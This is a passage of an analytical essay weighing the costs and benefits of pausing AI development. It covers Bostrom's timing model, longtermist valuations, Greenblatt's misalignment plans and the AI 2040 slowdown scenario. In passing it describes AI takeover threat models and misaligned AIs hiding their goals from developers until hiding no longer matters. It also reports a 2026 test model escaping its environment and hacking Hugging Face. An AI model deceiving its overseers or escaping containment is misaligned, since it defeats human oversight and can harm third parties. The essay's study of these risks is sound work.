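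The later models only change the percentage. Launching at a risk of 21% corresponds to killing about one person in five so that the rest can live for centuries, which most people would still refuse to do. Bostrom's distinction between killing people and allowing them to die is more helpful, at least to a government deciding whether to stop someone else's project, but it is less helpful to the company building the system, which does more than allow the risk.

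### A gain that may not come

The 1,400 years are an assumption about medicine that doesn't exist. Bostrom calls the number conservative, since superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections, and more radical technologies might extend life further. But the cutoff depends heavily on this assumption, and in his own case with a gain of 20 years it is only 33%. In the timing model, the death rate also falls on the day of the launch, whereas Bostrom notes elsewhere that new treatments must pass clinical trials and take time to spread around the world.

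Good anti-ageing treatments might also arrive without superintelligence, and Bostrom agrees that they could justify a much longer wait. In one variant, he lets the death rate fall to 0.07% as soon as capable systems exist, before anyone launches them. With an initial risk of 50%, the best pause in his first scenario grows from 1.3 years to 6.3, and to 14.9 if the discount rate is 1.5% instead of 3%. One critic complained that he models such a breakthrough without estimating how likely it is. Bostrom answered that technical progress on ageing has been slow, though AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he sees as another reason to pause as late as possible.

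Other readers objected that failure could be worse than death, because a few powerful people might control the AI and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. In the simple model, the worst outcome is losing 40 years of life. Any chance of a worse one lowers the acceptable risk, though nobody in the exchange estimated by how much.

### What people want besides longer lives

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Häggström agrees that well-aligned superintelligence could probably extend life enormously, but he objects to deciding for people on that basis. He thinks most people would refuse even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000, and he rejects the paternalism of telling them that they have misunderstood their own interests. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to give informed consent first, and he finds it shockingly elitist that Bostrom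 never mentions consent.

Bostrom answered a similar complaint from another reader by pointing out that a surgical patient normally makes the final decision, and that an analysis of the options can inform that decision without settling who should make it. That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't address Häggström's claim about what people want. If Häggström is right, the calculation leaves out most of what would inform the choice.

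Bostrom considers the wish to protect other people. An old person might want a later launch for the sake of their grandchildren, but a young person might want an earlier one for the sake of their parents. He thinks these wishes roughly cancel out. That may be true of wishes about particular relatives, but people alive today also want humanity to go on. A universal catastrophe would defeat that wish and an ordinary death does not, so the wish belongs in a calculation about existing people. Bostrom accepts that people have such preferences but leaves this one for a separate analysis of extinction risk.

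A small change to the simple model shows how much the omission could matter. If people value humanity's survival as much as their own remaining life, extinction is twice as bad for them, and the 44% cutoff with discounting falls to about 28%. If they value it ten times as much, the cutoff falls to about 7%. Without discounting, even the tenfold weight lowers the cutoff only from 97% to about 76%, because the 1,400 years still outweigh nearly everything else.

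### Leaving out future people

Bostrom says at the outset that he considers only existing people. This restriction surprised readers who knew his earlier work, in which he argued that even very long delays are worthwhile if they make extinction less likely. Häggström calls it a deniability clause because it lets Bostrom disown reckless policies as mere results of a calculation, while politicians and AI companies may still take them as advice. Another critic argued that the restriction determines the answer, because any earlier generation that counted only itself would have risked humanity's survival for a slim chance of living for ever.

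Bostrom doesn't claim that his starting point is right. He thinks it could be part of a more plausible view, and that philosophers normally work out what follows from positions that many people take seriously. He also argues that governments come closer to serving existing citizens than to serving everyone who might ever live, since they spend far more on present comforts than on preventing climate change. His critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from not minding whether humanity dies out. The criticism seems right about extinction, because a politician who learned that everyone would become infertile tomorrow would surely call it a disaster, even if everyone alive could expect a long and happy life.

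## Counting future generations: from "Astronomical Waste" to a calculation for an AI pause

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the second and third was much greater than the difference between the first and second, though he expected most people to believe the reverse.

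The number of deaths alone can't explain that judgement. With today's population, the 99% war would kill about 8.1 billion people, and the total war would kill only 82 million more. But those 82 million could rebuild civilisation, even if it took centuries, and their descendants could live on Earth for perhaps another billion years. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old, so a war that killed everyone would destroy nearly all of its possible history. Parfit seems to have been right about other people's views, judging by the survey that Shulman and Thornley cite.

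### How much delay a percentage point is worth

Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) used this idea to work out how much delay is worth accepting for greater safety. He first estimated the potential lives lost by delaying settlement of the Virgo Supercluster, a large group of galaxies that includes ours. It contains roughly 10¹³ stars (ten trillion), so if an average star could support ten billion people, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at a time. Each second of delay would then mean losing over ten trillion potential lives. If settlers used the stars' energy to run simulated human minds instead, the loss would be about 10²⁹ potential lives per second.

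This seems to imply that utilitarians, who want the greatest total well-being, should hurry. Bostrom concludes the opposite. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause lasts years or decades. If the future could last a billion years, a one-point cut in the chance of losing it is worth 1% of a billion years. So he values a percentage point of existential risk at more than 10 million years of delay. His definition of existential risk includes permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. (Later writers mostly use his phrase for the loss from never expanding, according to the *Astronomical waste* entry on the Effective Altruism Forum.)

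At this exchange rate, a one-year halt is worthwhile if it lowers existential risk by a ten-millionth of a percentage point. For people who count only the present generation and expect superintelligence to prevent nearly all deaths, the same halt has to lower the risk by about 0.75 percentage points, more than seven million times as much.

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom estimated how many people could live in the future. If Earth supports a billion people for a billion years, and each lives for a century, the total is 10¹⁶ lives. Settling the reachable universe would allow at least 10³⁴ years of biological human life, and simulated minds would allow at least 10⁵² lives of ordinary length. Even with the smallest figure, cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth as much as saving 100 million lives.

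These totals can be converted into years of output using Jones's model, in which 40 remaining years of life are worth 180 years of consumption, or 4.5 years of consumption for each year of life. At that rate, 10¹⁶ lives of a century each are worth about 550 million years of today's world output, compared with 120 years for the lives of everyone now alive. Shulman and Thornley think valuations of this kind are too high.

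### Shapira's calculation

Liron Shapira applies this reasoning to AI in *Pausing AI is positive expected value*, a defense of PauseAI, a movement that wants to stop the development of more capable AI. Critics say its supporters ignore the benefits of good AI, and that stopping progress would be a disaster too. Shapira answers by including very large benefits in the calculation.

He compares superintelligence by 2034 with superintelligence in 2100. He assigns zero value to a future in which AI never exceeds human intelligence, though he thinks that future would still contain at least a trillion lives worth living.

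| | Superintelligence by 2034 | Superintelligence in 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI goes right | 50% | 70% |
| Value if it goes right | $10²⁶ | $10²⁶ − $10²⁴ |
| Chance that AI goes wrong | 50% | 30% |
| Value if it goes wrong | −$10¹⁸ | −$10¹⁸ |
| Expected value | $5 × 10²⁵ | about $7 × 10²⁵ |

The $10²⁶ figure is the combined GDP of a trillion present-day Earths. The $10¹⁸ figure is the loss of a trillion future lives, valued at $1 million each. The $10²⁴ figure is a penalty for pausing, because billions of people would die of cancer and old age during the delay.

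Waiting is better by about $2 × 10²⁵, almost entirely because it raises the chance of success. The loss if AI goes wrong is a hundred-millionth of the gain if it goes right, so it barely affects the result. The delay reduces the gain by 1%, so waiting is better if it raises the chance of success from 50% to more than 50.5%. Even that 1% is generous to Shapira's critics, because if 5 billion people died during the delay, at $10 million each, the loss would be $5 × 10¹⁶, or 20 million times less than he allows.

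Shapira thinks the calculation should persuade anyone who puts the risk from building superintelligence now at 5% or more. At 5%, the penalty for delay matters more. To make up for it, success would have to rise from 95% to about 96%, so the extra 66 years would have to remove a fifth of the risk. He invites readers to add 20 points or more to their own chance of success, but someone who starts at 95% can add at most 5. He bases the 20 points on the premise that safety research needs time to catch up, but he doesn't estimate how much researchers would learn.

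The same numbers imply that a permanent halt would be a terrible mistake, because never building superintelligence is worth zero and building it by 2034 is worth $5 × 10²⁵. Building it would be better even if the chance of success were only slightly above one in 100 million, so a pause is valuable only if it ends. A commenter on Shapira's post objected that civilisation might collapse for good without superintelligence. A pause might also turn into a permanent ban. On Shapira's probabilities, waiting is still better if the combined chance of these two outcomes is below about 28%. If waiting raised the chance of success only from 50% to 52%, a combined chance of about 3% would cancel the gain.

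Shapira doubted that the risk of collapse would change his conclusion, and for a 66-year pause with a 20-point gain he is probably right. Toby Ord puts total existential risk this century at one in six and the risk from AI at 10%, which leaves about 7% for everything else, or a little under 0.08% a year. If superintelligence would quickly end the other dangers, a one-year halt has to reduce AI risk by up to 0.08 points to be worthwhile. That threshold is far above a ten-millionth of a point, and only about a tenth of the reduction required if only the present generation counts. For short halts, the two valuations therefore differ much less than the astronomical numbers suggest.

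### Which losses are permanent

For a longtermist, the damage from a catastrophe depends mainly on whether people recover, as the table shows for four outcomes. The table counts a comfortable life under AI rule as no loss to the people living it, so the last row leaves out the loss of control itself.

| Outcome | Loss to people alive now | Loss if the future is 10¹⁶ lives on Earth | Loss if people would have settled space |
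|---|---|---|---|
| 10% die, recovery takes a century | 10% | about 0.00001% | about 0.00001% or less |
| 99% die, recovery takes 1,000 years | 99% | about 0.0001% | about 0.0001% or less |
| Everyone dies | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| AIs take over, and people live well on Earth | 0% | 0% | nearly 100% |

Killing 99% of people is almost as bad as extinction for the present generation, but about a million times less bad for a longtermist if the survivors rebuild after a thousand-year delay. A longtermist would worry mostly that the survivors might never recover. A 1% chance of that would mean an expected loss of 1% of the whole future, about 10,000 times the loss from the delay.

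The loss from a peaceful takeover is harder to estimate because it depends on what humanity would otherwise have done. If humanity would have stayed on Earth anyway, the survivors could still have 10¹⁶ descendants living good lives. If people would otherwise have settled the reachable universe, those descendants would be a tiny fraction of the people who could have existed. Greenblatt argues that AIs might spare people because doing so would take less than a billionth of their resources, but this also implies that people would be left with very little.

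How many people a takeover would kill therefore matters much less here, as Greenblatt argues, provided that people never regain control. Forecasts of mass death are also a poor guide to the loss. The 2022 experts put three-quarters of their probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 on disasters short of extinction, which add little to the loss unless they are irreversible. Their forecasts leave out a takeover that kills no one, which would cause almost the full loss.

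An AI takeover also differs from a war that leaves Earth lifeless, because the AIs go on using the universe's resources. The commenter on Shapira's post said only uncertainty and caution about ethics kept them from valuing such AIs as highly as humans. Shapira replied that this was the crux, and that anyone who thought the AIs' future was good could use his formula to justify rushing. *The standard case for delaying AI* argues that the usual case for delay seems to rest on a preference for preserving the human species, since utilitarians should also count the well-being of future AIs.

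Suppose the AIs' future is worth a fraction s of a good one. With Shapira's other numbers, waiting until 2100 is still better unless s is above about 0.95. At s = 0.5, half the loss remains, which is still astronomical. The objection therefore holds only if AIs that took power against people's wishes would create almost as much well-being as people would have. That can't be ruled out, because people might waste the future as well. But the AIs might also be unconscious, or create no minds whose lives go well. They might also create enormous suffering, which would make s negative and strengthen the case for waiting.

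### Thorstad: a risky future is a short one

All these totals assume that people who survive AI would then survive for an extremely long time. The philosopher David Thorstad questions this assumption in *High risk, low reward* (2023), while accepting that future people count fully.

In his simplest model, every century of human existence has the same value v and the same risk r of extinction. The value of the future is then the sum of v × (1 − r)^i over all future centuries i, which equals v(1 − r)/r. The whole future is worth four centuries like this one if the risk is 20% per century, and 999 if it is 0.1%.

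Now suppose someone lowers the risk in this century alone, from r to (1 − f) × r. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Surviving it is worth v / r, counting this century and everything after it. The gain is therefore

f × r × v / r = f × v

Cutting the risk by a given fraction is worth the same however large the risk is. Halving a risk of 20% is worth exactly as much as halving a risk of 2%, because a more dangerous world has more risk to remove but a shorter future to protect. Even removing all of this century's risk is worth no more than one century. A measure that cuts the risk by a fixed number of percentage points, however, is worth less in a dangerous world than in a safe one.

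Thorstad then considers the case where later centuries are worth more than earlier ones, as they would be if people spread through space. The table gives the value of a 10% relative cut in this century's risk.

| Growth in the value of a century | Risk of 20% per century | Risk of 0.2% per century |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Linear | 0.5v | 50v |
| Quadratic | 4.5v | 49,950v |
| Cubic | 60.5v | 75 million v |

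With growth, the gain can be enormous, but only if the risk per century is low. Thorstad also doubts that cubic growth would last, because people would have to keep expanding in every direction for many centuries, and demographers project a shrinking population.

The astronomical figures are compatible with a high present risk only if the danger is temporary. This assumption, which Thorstad calls the "time of perils", is that risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. He compares someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of one weekend with someone who has the same chance every day for a year. If both could expect long and happy lives afterwards, it would make sense for the first person to spend a lot on safety, but the second would do better to enjoy the time left, because they are almost certain to die anyway.

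The next table gives the value of the same 10% cut when the risk is 20% per century during the perils.

| Risk per century afterwards | Perils last 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

Thorstad considers three reasons to expect the perils to end. The first is that humanity may grow wiser, as the astronomer Carl Sagan hoped and Ord similarly argues. Thorstad answers that neither explains how wisdom would cut risk by so much. Uniting the world, for example, would make governments care about at most twenty times as many people, since several countries already contain 5% of the world's population. The second is Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument that richer societies would spend more on safety. But his model attributes the risk to consumption, while the largest risks come from new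 technology, and it assumes that societies spend the ideal amount on safety. The third is that settling space would protect people from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risk this century at only 1 in 10,000.

Thorstad sets aside a fourth possibility in a footnote, that AI could end the perils by putting civilisation under a single entity able to manage the risks. For an intelligence explosion, this is the most important possibility. If a successful superintelligence ended the perils within this century and left a risk of 0.01% per century, the 10% cut would be worth about 200 centuries. Shapira's $10²⁶ therefore depends on how AI affects later risks. A single entity with that much power could also permanently take control from people, and several competing superintelligences might make later centuries more dangerous than this one.

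Thorstad's model still supports a halt if the halt costs little. At Jones's price for a year of life, a century with today's population is worth about 450 years of output. If the risk after an explosion stayed at 20% per century, surviving the explosion would be worth v / r, or five such centuries, which is 2,250 years of output. This is far below 550 million but almost 19 times the 120 years in Jones's baseline, so the action threshold in the running example would fall from 1 in 600 to about 1 in 11,000.

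Nobody knows the extinction risk in future centuries, and that uncertainty raises the expected length of humanity's future. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to assign a very high or very low probability to humans surviving for a billion years. Even a 1% chance of surviving that long with a billion people would be worth 5.5 million years of output. The critique also compares the economist Nicholas Stern's annual extinction risk of 0.1% with Yew-Kwang Ng's suggestion that Stern's figure is at least ten times too high. At 0.1%, humanity lasts 1,000 years on average, and at 0.01% it lasts 10,000. If the two are equally likely, the average is 5,500 years, the same as under a constant annual risk of about 0.018%. The average depends mostly on the more optimistic estimate, so Thorstad's argument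 would need near-certainty that risk will stay high. How far a decision should depend on small probabilities of a vast future is a separate problem.

### Tarsney: how long a difference lasts

Even if the future is very long, present choices may make no difference to most of it, a problem Christian Tarsney examines in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*. Suppose a halt prevents extinction in 2030. A later catastrophe might kill everyone anyway. Or, if people had died out, another intelligent species might have evolved on Earth or arrived from space and built a civilisation in their place. After either event, it would no longer matter whether people survived 2030.

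Tarsney assumes that such events occur at a constant rate of r per year, so the chance that a difference lasts t years is e^(−rt). If one occurs every 10,000 years on average, a difference has a 37% chance of lasting 10,000 years and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting 100,000.

He then compares spending $1 million on public health programmes in poor countries, which would add about 10,000 years of healthy life, with spending it on reducing existential risk. If people eventually settle space at a tenth of the speed of light, reducing existential risk does more good when r is below 0.000135 per year. If they stay in the solar system, r has to be below 0.000000012 per year, or about one event in 80 million years. Tarsney considers the first condition plausible but not obvious, and the second extremely demanding.

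These conditions are so strict partly because he deliberately assumes that $1 million achieves almost nothing. He supposes that all of humanity's work for the next thousand years could reduce the risk by one percentage point, and he gives the $1 million its proportional share, a cut of 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. The value of the work rises in direct proportion to this number. In the running example, with a 5% chance that an explosion is under way, a $1.2 trillion halt lowers extinction risk by 0.25 percentage points. That is about 2 × 10⁻⁹ per $1 million, or 100,000 times Tarsney's figure. If the benefits count from now, the halt does more good than the health programmes on an Earth-bound future as long as r is below about 0.12% per year, or one event in 800 years. (This is generous to the health programmes, because they could hardly spend $1.2 trillion as effectively as they spend $1 million.)

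Tarsney's calculation applies only to the part of the risk that a halt removes permanently. If the halt postpones a catastrophe by a year, the difference it makes lasts one year.

### People who would never exist

A more basic objection is that failing to create people harms no one. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, and people who never exist can't be worse off. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote that we are in favour of making people happy but neutral about making happy people.

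The view has awkward implications. Bostrom points out that almost any act with a large effect on the distant future also changes who is born, because different sperm fertilise different eggs. Suppose a government buries toxic waste that will leak in 300 years, and its decision also changes who meets and has children. The people the waste poisons would not have existed otherwise, so on this view the government has harmed none of them. Someone who is neutral about creating happy people may also have to be neutral about creating miserable ones, even if AIs fill the galaxy with suffering minds. Defenders can say that miserable lives count against an outcome while happy lives don't count in favour, but they have to explain the difference.

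Extinction still matters under this view. In 2003, Bostrom estimated that each of the six billion people then alive would lose about 40 years of life, a loss he put in the same range as world poverty, hunger and disease. He also noted that people who hold this view might want faster progress so that they live long enough to benefit from it, an idea he developed in his 2026 timing model. Extinction would also end art, science and every project that people expect others to continue. These losses could make it worse than eight billion separate deaths, even without counting future lives, but there is no agreed way to value them.

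In *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk*, Beckstead asks whether each additional period of human flourishing adds less value than the one before. If it does, D could be much smaller than the number of lives suggests. Someone might care a great deal whether humanity lasts another 10,000 years but very little whether it then lasts a billion. Bostrom replies that his conclusion requires only that some significant part of what matters keeps adding up. People who think that nothing keeps adding up in this way can reject the large numbers and still think extinction is harmful.

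### Discounting

Even a small discount rate greatly reduces the value of a vast future. In the simple model that Houlden summarised, the whole future is worth 20 times this year's welfare at a 5% annual discount rate and 100 times at 1%. With the 1% rate and Jones's value for a year of life, D would be about 450 years of output, not much more than the 360 years that Jones gets by adding one future generation.

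Discounting also removes most of Parfit's difference between the two wars. If recovery from the 99% war took 1,000 years, a 1% annual discount rate would give the recovered civilisation about 1/21,000 of its undiscounted weight. The 99% war would then be almost as bad as extinction, however long the survivors' descendants lasted.

The same rate implies that one death today is worse than 20,000 deaths in a thousand years, which is hard to defend if the only difference is the date. Thorstad notes that many philosophers reject preferring benefits merely because they come earlier. He suggests that opponents of longtermism do not need this preference, because high extinction risk already reduces the expected value of later centuries. An extinction risk of 20% per century has the same effect as a discount rate of about 0.2% a year. Unlike a preference for the present, that rate would fall if the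 world became safer.

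## How much risk a halt would remove: Greenblatt's five plans and AI 2040

Most of the thresholds so far assume that a halt removes half of the risk. The actual share depends on whether everyone stops, how long the halt lasts and what people learn in the meantime. A few researchers have estimated the risk both with and without a long slowdown, and their figures give a rough estimate of a, the avertable share.

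### Greenblatt's five plans

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) orders its plans by how much political will they need. There is also a Plan E, in which almost nobody tries to reduce the risk.

| Plan | Who acts | Time and effort for safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years, with heavy investment and slow, controlled progress |
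| B | The US government | A lead of 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading AI company | A lead of 2 to 9 months, then a quick and perhaps makeshift handover of the work to AIs |
| D | A small team inside a company that mostly doesn't care | A little computing power, used to get research out of the AIs and prepare a handover |
| E | Almost nobody | Close to none |

Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E, so going from Plan E to Plan A removes 68 percentage points, or 91% of the risk. If the risk is q without a halt and h with one, the halt removes q − h. This difference equals a × q, so two such figures give a × q without a separate estimate of a.

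If a takeover would kill half of humanity, as Greenblatt guesses, D is 60 years of output. The next table shows how the case for a halt depends on the risk without one, assuming a halt always lowers that risk to Plan A's 7%. The starting risk in the first row is Greenblatt's figure for a plan, and the others are round numbers for illustration.

| Takeover risk without a halt | Points removed (a × q) | Avertable share (a) | Action threshold |
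|---|---|---|---|
| 75% (Plan E) | 68 | 91% | 1 in 4,100 |
| 50% | 43 | 86% | 1 in 2,600 |
| 25% | 18 | 72% | 1 in 1,100 |
| 10% | 3 | 30% | 1 in 180 |

The halt in the first row removes about 23 times as much risk as the one in the last. A halt adds less under Plan C than under Plan E because a company in Plan C would spend a lead of several months on safety anyway, which would remove some of the risk. But a government that lets companies race with no safety effort is unlikely to order a halt.

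Time alone would remove less than the full 68 points of risk. A world that managed ten years of international cooperation would probably also have better-informed governments and more careful companies, which would account for some of the lower risk. Plan D differs from Plan E mainly in effort, so more effort could close part of the gap without any halt. Plan A also includes ten years of well-funded safety work, and a halt without useful research might remove very little risk.

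Greenblatt concludes that most effort should go into making Plans C and D work better, even though Plan A has the lowest risk. That makes sense for someone who can influence AI companies but can't bring about a treaty, though a government that could negotiate one faces a different choice.

### Why more time might help

Greenblatt also thinks a shorter, well-timed pause of two years would cut the risk of takeover by half or perhaps a third. He puts that risk at about 30%, so the pause would remove 10 to 15 percentage points.

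He would pause only if progress would otherwise be very fast and nobody had a robust solution to alignment. The pause would start around the point when AIs can do all the work relevant to safety. It would stop AIs from becoming more generally capable, but companies could keep putting existing systems to use. The aim is a gap of at least two and a half years between AIs that can automate AI research and AIs that are far beyond human ability. Without a pause, he thinks that gap could be less than a year, and possibly less than four months.

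He argues partly from the amount of safety work a pause would allow. By default, he expects safety to get a few months at the critical stage and perhaps 7% of the effort. With the pause, it might get two years and 70%, roughly ten times as much of each. Safety work done before the critical stage might not carry over, because the systems would be so different.

A hundredfold increase in work that only halves the risk implies steeply diminishing returns. If each doubling of work cuts the risk by the same fraction, that fraction is only about 10%. A two-year pause that left the share of effort at 7% would amount to a tenfold increase in work, which on this curve would cut the risk by 29% instead of 50%. More than half of the benefit would therefore come from the extra time alone. The curve is only an illustration, though, and the work might achieve nothing until some breakthrough and then a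 great deal.

Greenblatt's other reason is that people need time to see how AIs behave when they take over important work. In a very fast explosion, people might have to rely on AIs completely only a few months after the AIs became good enough to do the safety research. Some of that work would be too open-ended for anyone to check directly, and problems might appear that never showed up in easier tasks.

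He estimates that each year of delay is as bad as 0.5% of people dying, and that a takeover is about as bad as 60% of people dying, allowing for the chance that the AIs mistreat survivors. A two-year pause then does harm equivalent to 1% of people dying and prevents harm equivalent to 6% to 9%. He puts the takeover risk at 30%, so a year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers that risk by about a fortieth of its value. Someone who put the risk at 3% would need a cut of about a quarter.

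### A slowdown to 2040

The proposal closest to Greenblatt's Plan A is *AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published in July 2026. Its six authors, who include Thomas Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, present it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree on a slowdown that each can verify, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

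AI 2040 also calls its proposal Plan A. The plan bans rapid intelligence explosions driven by automated AI research and requires companies to publish how they train their most advanced models. Several companies in several countries reach similar levels of capability. In the mid-2030s they pause once their AIs match the best human experts, and they use those AIs to work on alignment. The pause can continue if alignment remains unsolved.

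Besides averting an AI takeover, the slowdown is meant to give governments time to make policy, keep power from concentrating in a few companies or countries, and soften mass job losses, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo says it is also meant to prevent a war between great powers, started by a country that fears its rival will reach superintelligence first.

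In that interview, recorded in July 2026, Kokotajlo says it is more likely than not that AIs would turn on people under current conditions. According to the show's summary, the chance of total catastrophe is roughly 15% even if governments adopt Plan A. If the risk without the plan is at least 50%, the plan would remove at least 35 points, or 70% of the risk. But the 15% may cover more kinds of disaster than the 50% does, because a total catastrophe could include a permanent dictatorship. In that case, the plan would remove more than 35 points. The same uncertainty makes the 15% hard to compare with Greenblatt's 7% for takeover.

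The authors put the chance that governments adopt Plan A, or something like it, at 5% to 20%. Multiplying that by 35 points gives an expected reduction in overall risk of only 2 to 7 points, which is the relevant figure for forecasting. A US president deciding whether to propose the deal should instead multiply the 35 points by the chance that China accepts and keeps it, which would be much higher once one side had committed.

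A slow world might also give up fewer benefits than it sounds. In the scenario, the economy roughly doubles every year, and by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans still have jobs. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the scenario's writing, says he thinks people would still get a cure for cancer by 2035. If he is right, a year of delay would lead to far fewer deaths than in Bostrom's model, because medicine would keep improving before superintelligence arrived. But these growth rates come from a scenario, and if growth before 2040 were much slower, the death toll would be much closer to the one in Bostrom's model.

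### Would a pause backfire?

In 2023 the researcher Nora Belrose argued in an essay that a pause on AI would probably do more harm than good. She thought it would slow alignment research, which depends on experimenting with capable systems. She also expected research to move to countries with weaker rules during the pause, and progress to jump when it ended. These effects would lower a, and if they were serious enough, a would be negative, meaning that a halt increased the risk.

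**Weaker safety research.** A more recent critic of pausing, who puts the chance that AI drives humanity extinct at only about 4%, makes the same point. He thinks safety research improves through constant feedback from new technology and its real-world use, and that a one-year pause would interrupt that feedback and hardly change the risk.

Kokotajlo accepts a version of this. He thinks a decade probably wouldn't be enough if only humans did the research, but that it might take a few years with a billion aligned, human-level AIs thinking at a hundred times human speed. An early halt would leave researchers without those AIs. Like Bostrom's case for a short, late pause, this argument favours letting capabilities grow for a while before stopping.

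But the objection was stronger in 2023 than it is now. A pause then would have left researchers with chatbots that could do little by themselves. Today's systems write most of the code at some AI companies, and in the summer of 2026 a model that OpenAI was testing broke out of its test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. A pause now would leave researchers with much more to study.

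Kokotajlo also doubts that ordinary feedback is enough. If an AI understood its situation well and wanted something its developers didn't, it might hide this until hiding no longer mattered, so tests could miss the most dangerous failures. An explosion that took a few months would also leave little time to learn from feedback.

Kokotajlo is more worried about what happens if an agreement collapses. Companies would have kept building data centres during the slowdown, so they could resume with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power. The explosion would then go faster than if nobody had slowed down.

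This can be added to the decision rule. Let b be the chance that the agreement breaks down, h the risk if it holds, and k the risk after a breakdown. The risk with a halt is then

b × k + (1 − b) × h

and the halt makes things safer overall only if b is less than (q − h) / (k − h). With Kokotajlo's rough figures, q is 50% and h is 15%. Suppose the faster restart raises k to 70%. The halt then helps as long as the chance of a breakdown is below 64%. Someone who starts with a risk of 10%, expects a halt to lower it to 5%, and thinks a bad restart would raise it to 20% should support the halt only if a breakdown is less than 33% likely. If a breakdown merely returned everyone to the original risk (k = q), the halt could never make things worse, although each ten points of breakdown risk would remove a tenth of its benefit.

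AI 2040 therefore proposes making k equal to q. Under its plan, if the deal collapses, both sides destroy the computing power built since the deal began. Each country could hold a kill switch for its rival's new data centres, or the US could build its new ones in Mongolia and China in Canada, where the other side could destroy them without a war. Governments seem unlikely to agree to this easily. Kokotajlo himself expects complicated negotiations about who can destroy what, and thinks it very plausible that they would fail.

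An AI agreement could well break down. Alexander points out that the START and New START treaties limited nuclear weapons for a few decades, but Russia and the United States fell out over Ukraine, and New START was in trouble by 2023 and expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. He concludes that an AI agreement should achieve its goals within a decade or two.

Slowdowns have also collapsed in some of the AI Futures Project's roughly 100 tabletop exercises, in which players act as governments, companies and AIs. About ten exercises began with the US and China informally agreeing to something like Plan A, and these went much better on average. In one of them, though, the two countries limited computing power without learning what companies used it for. Few people could work with the AIs, so alignment research made little progress. A couple of years later a new administration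 dropped the limits, AI progressed very quickly to superintelligence, and misaligned AIs took over. Kokotajlo recalls something like this happening about twice. The games are weak evidence about the size of the risk, because the person playing the AIs usually decided whether they were aligned. But they illustrate how a change of government could end a slowdown before it had made AI much safer.

A halt in one country could let less careful developers elsewhere take the lead. An agreement between the US and China would address most of this risk, since nearly all advanced chips come from companies that one or the other can influence. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could locate 98.5% of existing AI chips. Alexander reports its calculation that a secret project using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. The AI Futures Project puts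 such a project's chance of success below 10% in its scenario and concludes that it wouldn't be worth trying. One reader objected that China could gain by slowing America down, even if its secret project never succeeded.

Kokotajlo now thinks the US should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. He argues that Chinese progress mostly builds on American progress, so slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. This only partly addresses Belrose's worry, because a country that copies the leader can still catch up during a long pause.

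Limits on better algorithms would be harder to enforce than limits on chips. A commenter on the announcement imagines an Indian company that presents a new training method as a way to make its chatbot smoother. Academics suspect it also makes the model smarter, but India's lenient regulator approves it, and companies in Europe and America copy it before anyone can object. The commenter doubts that governments could slow this kind of progress by more than a factor of two, and expects companies and countries that get around the rules to gain an advantage.

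Another commenter thinks researchers would probably discover an algorithm so efficient that superintelligence could run on modest hardware, so limits on data centres would not prevent extinction. They want governments to restrict what AI researchers can publish. Kokotajlo's group is open to tougher rules if there is enough political will, but worries that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. The disagreement is partly technical. Someone else in the thread estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of computing power, in which case limits on chips would slow that progress too.

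A halt could also add a risk that Belrose's three objections leave out, because whoever enforced it would have a lot of power. The critic with the 4% estimate fears that an international pause committee would make the world less free. Greenblatt and Kokotajlo both expect the opposite. In a fast explosion, a company six months ahead of its rivals might gain an overwhelming advantage, whereas at a slower pace the same lead matters much less. However, in one of the Plan A exercises, researchers solved alignment and the US president still became a dictator, then divided the world with Xi Jinping.

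### The case for a full shutdown

Some people would stop AI development altogether instead of slowing it. AI 2040 calls this option Plan S, and one of the authors says it "might even be better than Plan A". Kokotajlo's main objection is that a shutdown would not last. He also worries that a secret project could eventually overtake a world that had stopped, and that stopping would give up the benefits of human-level AI, which he thinks people could probably control.

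A commenter proposed a way to make a shutdown last. Governments would destroy many of the existing AI chips, the factories that make them, and the lithography machines that print the most advanced designs. They would also disperse the teams that know how to build all of this. Even if the agreement collapsed, the commenter expects that rebuilding the supply chain and training advanced AIs would take 10 to 20 years, during which governments could negotiate again.

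In the formula above, this lowers k, because a restart would begin with less computing power instead of more. It may also lower b, since factories are much easier to inspect than ideas. In a comment on the same page, Oliver Habryka, or someone with a very similar view, suggests a milder version called "Plan A*", in which governments heavily restrict the supply of chips but let algorithms improve. The commenter says this could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios.

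The authors reply that a secret project with 100,000 chips would gain little under Plan A, when everyone else has powerful AI, but could gain a decisive advantage in a world where others lack it. The commenter thinks there is more than a 70% chance that spies would uncover such a project, and that a country willing to blow up its own chip factories would then bomb it. Chips also wear out, perhaps after five years, and the project would have trouble replacing them.

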